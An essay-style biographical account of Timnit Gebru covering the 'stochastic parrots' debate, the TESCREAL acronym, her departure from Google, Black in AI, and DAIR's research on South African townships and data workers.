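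In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann's original hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from the expected count. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson meant the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ironically, but so many readers took it as an insult to the models that he added a note explaining the joke.

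17 million lines can't pass a proof checker by luck, so the prediction of low ability is wrong, and so is the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball. The sentence about linguistic form is harder to refute. Lean accepts or rejects a proof by applying rules to strings of symbols, which requires no understanding of what a prime number is, so one can insist that the models only manipulated form. But if manipulating form is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can no longer infer much from that sentence about what LLMs cannot do.

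The proof has less bearing on whether models represent the world outside mathematics. For that, experiments like the one with Othello are better evidence.

### The authors' replies in 2026

Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, both responded to the dispute in 2026. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a set of "frequently unasked questions", Bender (2026) replied that the phrase is a metaphor, not a hypothesis, so it makes no sense to ask whether an experiment has disproved it. Mitchell argued in a post that "AI" is not a stochastic parrot, because the paper had applied the phrase to LLMs and not to AI in general.

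Both replies correct real misreadings. A chatbot that searches the web and runs code is more than an LLM, and people do attack the metaphor as if it were a theory. But neither reply addresses the Othello result, because the sentence denying "any model of the world" is a literal claim about the text that an LLM generates.

A better defence would depend on the word "grounded". Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and critic of AI, tried one in *🎯🦜* (2026), a line-by-line reading of the passage. He allows that a model may have a picture of its own closed world, built from how people talk, but argues that it has no contact with the actual state of things. If a chatbot looks up whether a train has left, it receives the timetable as more text. This reading makes the claim defensible, but gives it a narrower meaning than most readers would find there. Salvaggio had most trouble with the passage's denial of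 any model of the reader's mind, because companies put so much effort into fitting a language model's answers to an imagined reader.

He had already stopped using the phrase for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and often combine several models. In *On Flocks*, a Cybernetic Forests post from earlier in 2026, he wrote that he had tried "stochastic flocks" for them, but found that people often stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". Bender told him that the hostility was "not unrelated to misogyny", and he agreed. He still thinks the paper's criticisms hold, and says that serious critics never based their case on the systems being useless.

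The warning about accountability in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" has held up best. A footnote suggests that one way to tell real communication from controlled text generation is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A model could fail this test even if it represented the world very well.

### Where TESCREAL came from

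Gebru's other well-known term, "TESCREAL", has a clearer origin. Émile P. Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) wrote "I coined the term" and said it appeared in a then-unpublished paper that Torres was writing with Gebru. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both Torres and Gebru with the word.

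Gebru supplied the question. At the Truthdig event she said that she had approached Torres about a paper on how eugenics had influenced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The draft kept stalling because so many of its characters belonged to several movements at once. Torres's example was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, helped to found longtermism and has close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists. The acronym saved them from repeating such lists. These are its parts, as Torres described them at the event:

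| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | An AI that can improve itself will soon far surpass humans |
| Cosmism | Humanity's successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason much better |
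| Effective altruism | People should work out how to do the most good, and do it |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the far future matter most |

Longtermism depends on very large numbers. Torres cited an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, compared with 1.3 billion now living in severe poverty. A project with a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of securing that future would have an expected value of 10¹⁸ lives, over 700 million times the number of people now in severe poverty. Not all longtermists accept arguments from such tiny probabilities, but Gebru recalled hearing a similar argument more than ten years earlier as a reason to work on AI before anything else.

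### The argument about eugenics and AGI

Gebru and Torres published the finished paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. They argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They divide eugenics into two waves, as Jaiswal (2025) also notes in a summary of the paper, likewise titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. At the event, Torres explained that the first wave tried to change who had children. The second, from the 1970s, looked to genetic engineering and other new technologies that could alter people directly. Transhumanism connects the two waves because first-wave eugenicists developed the idea of going beyond humanity. The other six ideologies grew up around transhumanism.

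Gebru and Torres say that the old prejudices, including racism and ableism, remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. They also say that companies use the language of "safety" and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability while their products harm marginalised people.

The paper ends by asking researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead of AGI. Engineers can test a system against its specification, but nobody can write a specification for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru applied the same thinking to datasheets, an idea she took from electronics. Someone who found the paper's history of eugenics unconvincing could still accept this advice. Following it, though, would mean giving up any benefits that come from pursuing AGI. In the reference entry *TESCREAL*, Torres lists Anthropic among the companies racing to build it.

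### Who uses the term, and who objects

The term "TESCREAL" spread quickly in 2023. The *Financial Times* and Business Insider used it, and the investor Marc Andreessen for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Since then, its users seem to have been mostly its two inventors and people who share their outlook. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, hosted a discussion of eugenics and technology between both inventors and a writer whose 2025 book covers the subject, and Globaia made a public guide to the paper. The term has not become common among the people it describes.

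Some of the people labelled "TESCREAL" say the term describes nothing. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh argued in 2023 that the acronym lumps movements with incompatible beliefs into something like a conspiracy and condemns them by association. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label "actually tell[s] us anything". An effective altruist who buys mosquito nets may not want to live forever, and people grouped under the label disagree about whether to build AGI or stop it.

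In response, Torres accepts that accelerationists and "doomers" differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, but says they share a vision of a future in which humans become digital, live forever and colonise space. Gebru calls the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", and points out that the people involved attend one another's conferences and fund the same companies. According to Globaia's guide, not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all of the views, and many who work on AI do not know of the connection.

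The overlap makes the term useful for writing the history of a few laboratories and their donors, but the term works badly as a label for individuals, and Gebru has used it that way. In May 2023 she tweeted that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and cited people like Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Someone can fear that AI will escape control without sharing Bostrom's hopes for the future, so the criticism that Gebru was assigning guilt by association seems fair in this case.

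### Existential risk and regulation

In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, an interview broadcast by Democracy Now! on 1 October 2026, Gebru again said that claims of a threat to humanity's existence are overblown. She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. She argued that Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent, then lobby to police themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

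"Faulty" and "unreliable" describe many AI products well, but after the Riemann proof it is hard to dismiss all talk of very capable systems as marketing, even if it may still serve the companies. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio responded to a related complaint, that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, by arguing that governments should deal with both. That year he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, supported a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies did resist liability, as Gebru says they do, but in this case the people warning about existential risk supported it.

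## Black in AI, the DAIR Institute and research outside the companies

Gebru's distrust of companies that police themselves extends to research, because AI companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI's harms. To change who does this work, she co-founded Black in AI, which helps Black researchers enter the existing field, and founded DAIR, which tries to do research without depending on the companies.

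### Black in AI and the visa refusals

At the 2015 NeurIPS conference, Gebru saw only a few other Black researchers among about 3,700 people. The next year, she counted five Black men and no Black women besides herself among 8,500 attendees, according to *How a Black Woman is Making AI a Force for Equity* (2025), a profile by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity that supports DAIR.

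In 2017 Gebru and Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who now teaches at Berkeley, founded Black in AI. It held its first workshop that December alongside NeurIPS in Long Beach, California, where Black researchers gave talks and showed posters. Later workshops added travel grants and help with visas. The group's programme for graduate school applicants pays application fees, holds online classes and pairs applicants with mentors. The programme helped more than 200 potential applicants in the 2021 admissions season, though nobody knows how many would have been admitted anyway. The MacArthur Foundation gave the group $10,000 in 2018, $150,000 in 2019 and $300,000 in 2020.

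Travel grants could not help researchers who were refused visas. NeurIPS met in Canada in 2018 and 2019, and in 2018 Canada refused visas to dozens of Africans. Less than a month before the 2019 meeting, the workshop's organiser, Victor Silva, counted 24 refusals, 40 approvals and more than 70 pending applications among researchers from Africa and South America. Canada had thus refused more than a third of those applications it had decided.

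Another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, chose Addis Ababa for its 2020 meeting partly because of the visa problem. The pandemic forced that meeting online, and the conference did not meet in Africa until 2023, in Kigali. Black in AI probably deserves part of the credit, because it had helped to make the visa refusals public.

Two African efforts began independently of Gebru. The Deep Learning Indaba, a summer school for African students of machine learning, first met in Johannesburg in September 2017, three months before the first Black in AI workshop. Masakhane, a volunteer network that started in 2019, builds translation and other software for African languages.

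### The dispute at Google

In 2020 Gebru and her co-authors submitted the "stochastic parrots" paper to a conference. Google's managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of all Google employees. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the authors had not waited for the company's internal review and had ignored too much recent research on reducing bias and energy use.

Gebru replied by email that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. If not, she would work out a leaving date with the company after a suitable interval. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, a research division, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, saying that it accepted her resignation.

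Gebru maintains that she never resigned, and writes on her social media profile that Google fired her for describing the dangers of large language models and for "raising awareness about workplace discrimination". Much of the press sided with her on the wording. Fortune (2022), for example, ran an Associated Press story saying that Google had "pushed her out". The two sides agree on most of the sequence of events. Her description fits it better than Google's, because she had offered to discuss a departure date if the company refused her terms, and Google chose the date without discussing it.

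Dean's criticism of the paper had some basis, at least on energy, where Google researchers later disputed one of the paper's main estimates. But conference reviewers usually deal with omissions of relevant research, and the paper passed their review.

About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter of protest, and nine members of Congress wrote to Google asking for an explanation. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, criticised Google publicly. In February 2021 Google dismissed her too, after she reportedly used automated scripts to search company files for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its security rules. Dean later announced changes to how Google reviewed papers on sensitive topics and handled some departures. Black in AI and two similar groups, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, refused further money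 from Google.

In a lecture at Stanford in May 2022, Gebru said that discussion of ethics achieves nothing "if our institutions don't allow for this kind of work to take place". She gave the example of a Moroccan colleague whom she had hired two weeks before she left Google. He tried to tell people at the company that Morocco's government was using social media to harass journalists and citizens, and that friends of his had gone to prison, but nothing changed.

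Companies sometimes pay for criticism of their own industry and even their own products. Microsoft employed Gebru when Gender Shades reported the failures of Microsoft's classifier, and Google employed her when she and Mitchell proposed model cards. But companies can stop paying for such work at any time, and researchers who cannot predict when have a reason to choose safer subjects.

### How DAIR works

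Gebru launched DAIR on 2 December 2021, a year after leaving Google. HOLO's *Dr. Timnit Gebru Launches Research Institute to Counter Big Tech’s Pervasive Influence* (2021) put its initial funding at $3.7 million. The money came from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundations, according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute On Anniversary of Ouster* (2021). Early in 2022, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the developer Dylan Baker left Google to join her, Hanna as director of research.

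"Distributed" in the institute's name refers to its staff, who work from their own countries. Gebru argued at Stanford that this keeps expertise where people need it, instead of drawing it to California. This arrangement also fits her view that AI developers should work "context by context, community by community" and stop trying to build one model for everybody.

DAIR also hires people for what they know about a harm, whether or not they know computer science. Meron Estifanos, an early research fellow, had spent her career defending refugees in the Sinai and had no technical background in AI. Gebru said academics typically interview people like Estifanos and publish the findings under their own names. At DAIR, Estifanos would draw a salary and put her own name on the work. Gebru also wanted her staff to publish more slowly than is normal in AI, where researchers rush from one conference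 deadline to the next.

### Mapping the legacy of apartheid

Under apartheid, South Africa's Group Areas Act of 1950 forced Black, Coloured and Indian people out of the cities and into townships on the outskirts. South Africa repealed the act in 1991, but many townships still stand beside much richer suburbs. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset meant to let researchers follow how these neighbourhoods change across the country. Raesetje Sefala, who led the work from Johannesburg, comes from a township in Limpopo province.

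Sefala and colleagues had satellite images of South Africa for every year from 2006 to 2017. To train a model, they also needed to know what kind of neighbourhood each part of an image showed. The 2011 census maps divided the country into small areas by land use. But the maps put townships and suburbs in the same category, "formal residential", so they didn't show the difference the researchers wanted to study.

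Sefala and colleagues recruited ten graduate students, who between them had grown up in all nine provinces, to go through 1,655 places and mark the townships. The students often checked with relatives or residents. A place counted as a township if at least three students marked it, or if one did and a source such as Wikipedia also listed it. The researchers then added the locations of 12.5 million buildings so that the model could distinguish built-up land from empty land.

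They trained a model to sort each pixel of an image into a type of land, and used its mistakes to improve the labels:

| Labels | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Census areas, 12 types | 61% | 0.0151 |
| Census areas and buildings, 12 types | 92.94% | 0.6299 |
| Census areas and buildings, 4 types | 96.14% | 0.7578 |

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for lucky guesses. If p is the share of pixels that the model gets right and c is the share it would get right by chance, then

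kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The first model's accuracy, p, was 0.61 and its kappa was 0.0151, so the accuracy expected by chance, c, was about 0.604. The model had learned almost nothing, because most of its training images showed farmland and it could score well by predicting "farm". Correcting for chance also matters for the finished dataset, because empty land covers 97.6% of it. A program that labelled every pixel "empty" would be 97.6% accurate but would fail to identify any land that wasn't empty.

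The final four types are wealthy, non-wealthy, non-residential and empty. When the team trained a model on eight provinces and tested it on the ninth, the model classified 81% to 86% of pixels correctly. That is a good result for places outside its training data, though "wealthy" is a rough label that covers farms as well as suburbs.

The team's findings about change are much weaker. They compared Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, in 2011 and 2017, and estimated that about 60% of newly developed land had become wealthy housing and about 30% non-wealthy housing. Other research on the province also found that wealthy housing dominated construction. But the team had no labels for 2017, so they compared the model's predictions for that year with the known labels for 2011, and every wrong prediction looked like a real change. By this method, only about 45% of the pixels labelled wealthy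 in 2011 were still wealthy in 2017. That seems far too much change to be real, and Sefala and colleagues called the results preliminary.

The project was cheap compared with a land-use map of the Chesapeake Bay area in the United States, which cost $1.3 million and covers about a seventh as much land. Sefala and colleagues release their data only on request and for non-commercial purposes, because insurers or armed forces could misuse it. DAIR's *Read our NeurIPS Paper* offers a map on which residents can report mistakes. RWJF writes that the data shows vacant land that could be used for housing in underserved areas, but does not name any housing that resulted.

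The project was only partly independent of the companies. Sefala received a research award and computing credits from Google, one co-author worked there, and Nvidia and the Deep Learning Indaba provided a graphics card as a prize. The project also predates DAIR. A 2020 thesis at the University of the Witwatersrand, *Using satellite images and computer vision*, described an earlier version of the dataset.

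### Paying data workers to study their own jobs

Data workers label the examples that AI systems learn from and remove violent or illegal posts from social media. Gebru said at Stanford that moderators in Nairobi who handled violent material for Meta earned as little as $1.50 an hour. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with the Weizenbaum Institute and TU Berlin, pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces.

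The sociologist Milagros Miceli conceived the Data Workers' Inquiry and had trouble funding it. On the project's website, she recalls funders who "nodded politely" until they understood that workers would name the companies exploiting them. Gebru was the first to agree. The original project ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, and its work has continued since.

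The method comes from Karl Marx, who in 1880 sent French workers a list of 100 questions about their conditions. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* explains how Miceli, Dinika and colleagues adapted it. They paid 25 workers in ten countries €35 an hour, the pay of a junior researcher in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours each. The workers had training in research methods, an adviser and a budget for expenses. They chose their own questions, interviewed their colleagues and decided what form the results would take. Local lawyers checked every piece before publication because many workers had signed confidentiality agreements.

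The group produced 21 works, including podcasts, comics, films and written reports. Three people who moderated Meta's platforms in Germany made a podcast that named Meta and their direct employer, Telus Digital. They used false names, distorted their voices, and spoke German because their accents in English might have identified them. They also wrote a letter of demands, which Miceli read aloud at a European Parliament hearing. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker living in Colombia, made an animated film and later testified to the Parliament.

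The project's clearest practical result was a fund that paid for new passports and tickets home for 11 women in Kenya. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator for Meta at the outsourcing firm Sama, was interviewing migrant women about violence and their dependence on work visas when she learned that some migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs, with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers then set up the fund. The interviews were also hard on Ranta, and the project brought in a trauma therapist for her and the others.

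Salim Wagner, in *Rethinking the Inquiry*, contrasts this approach with research that treats people as passive subjects. The organisers accepted only workers who were already involved in organising their colleagues, partly because such people were better prepared for the risks. The accounts are therefore good evidence that these abuses happen, but not of how common they are among data workers generally.

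DAIR's work on African languages is at an earlier stage. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a co-founder of the translation company Lesan, is exploring an "Internet for our Elders" with Gebru and Hanna. It would rely on speech, so that people who speak languages such as Tigrinya could use it without reading or typing.

### What independence costs

DAIR depends on foundations rather than companies for its funding. This is an improvement, because the Ford Foundation does not sell the systems that DAIR criticises. But foundations have preferences too, as Miceli found, and they can decline to renew a grant. In Satyanarayana's June 2026 interview, Gebru said that American science first needs to separate its incentives from corporations and the military, and that "the funding needs to come from a different place", but she did not say where.

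The institute is also much smaller than the companies' laboratories. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, at least 27 times DAIR's launch funding. DAIR cannot build such a model for comparison or see how OpenAI trained its own. It partly gets around this by learning from data workers, who know things about the industry that companies do not publish. Outsiders can also test a product once it is on sale, as Gender Shades did. But DAIR has lost the chance to try ideas out on the people who build the products, as the datasheets team had done.

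Gebru responds to the shortage of money by attempting different things. In 2026 she gave the example of Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that makes tools for reviving a language and built its own computing cluster instead of renting from Google or Amazon. She said that "constraints breed innovation" and that DAIR had tried to adopt some of Te Hiku's practices. This approach is plausible for a translation tool or a map of townships, but it does not help anyone who needs to examine the largest models from the inside.

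No other institute appears to have said publicly that it copied DAIR, and Gebru said only that she was "hoping somebody else can get inspired by us". Parts of the model would be easy to borrow. For example, the Data Workers' Inquiry has published its contracts and consent forms for anyone to reuse.

### The Right Livelihood Award and "Deep Unlearning"

On 30 September 2026 Gebru became one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, a Stockholm-based prize founded in 1980 for work towards a more just and peaceful world. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) commended her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and for pioneering technology based on justice and people's own experience. The other winners were a Pakistani lawyer, a Georgian legal rights group and a network of women farmers in southern Africa. The foundation chose the four from 200 nominations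 across 72 countries, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The prize is good evidence that people who share its aims respect her, but it does not measure DAIR's impact.

Simon & Schuster will publish her book, "Deep Unlearning", part memoir and part manifesto, in the United States on 16 February 2027, and Verso will publish it in Britain on 2 March.
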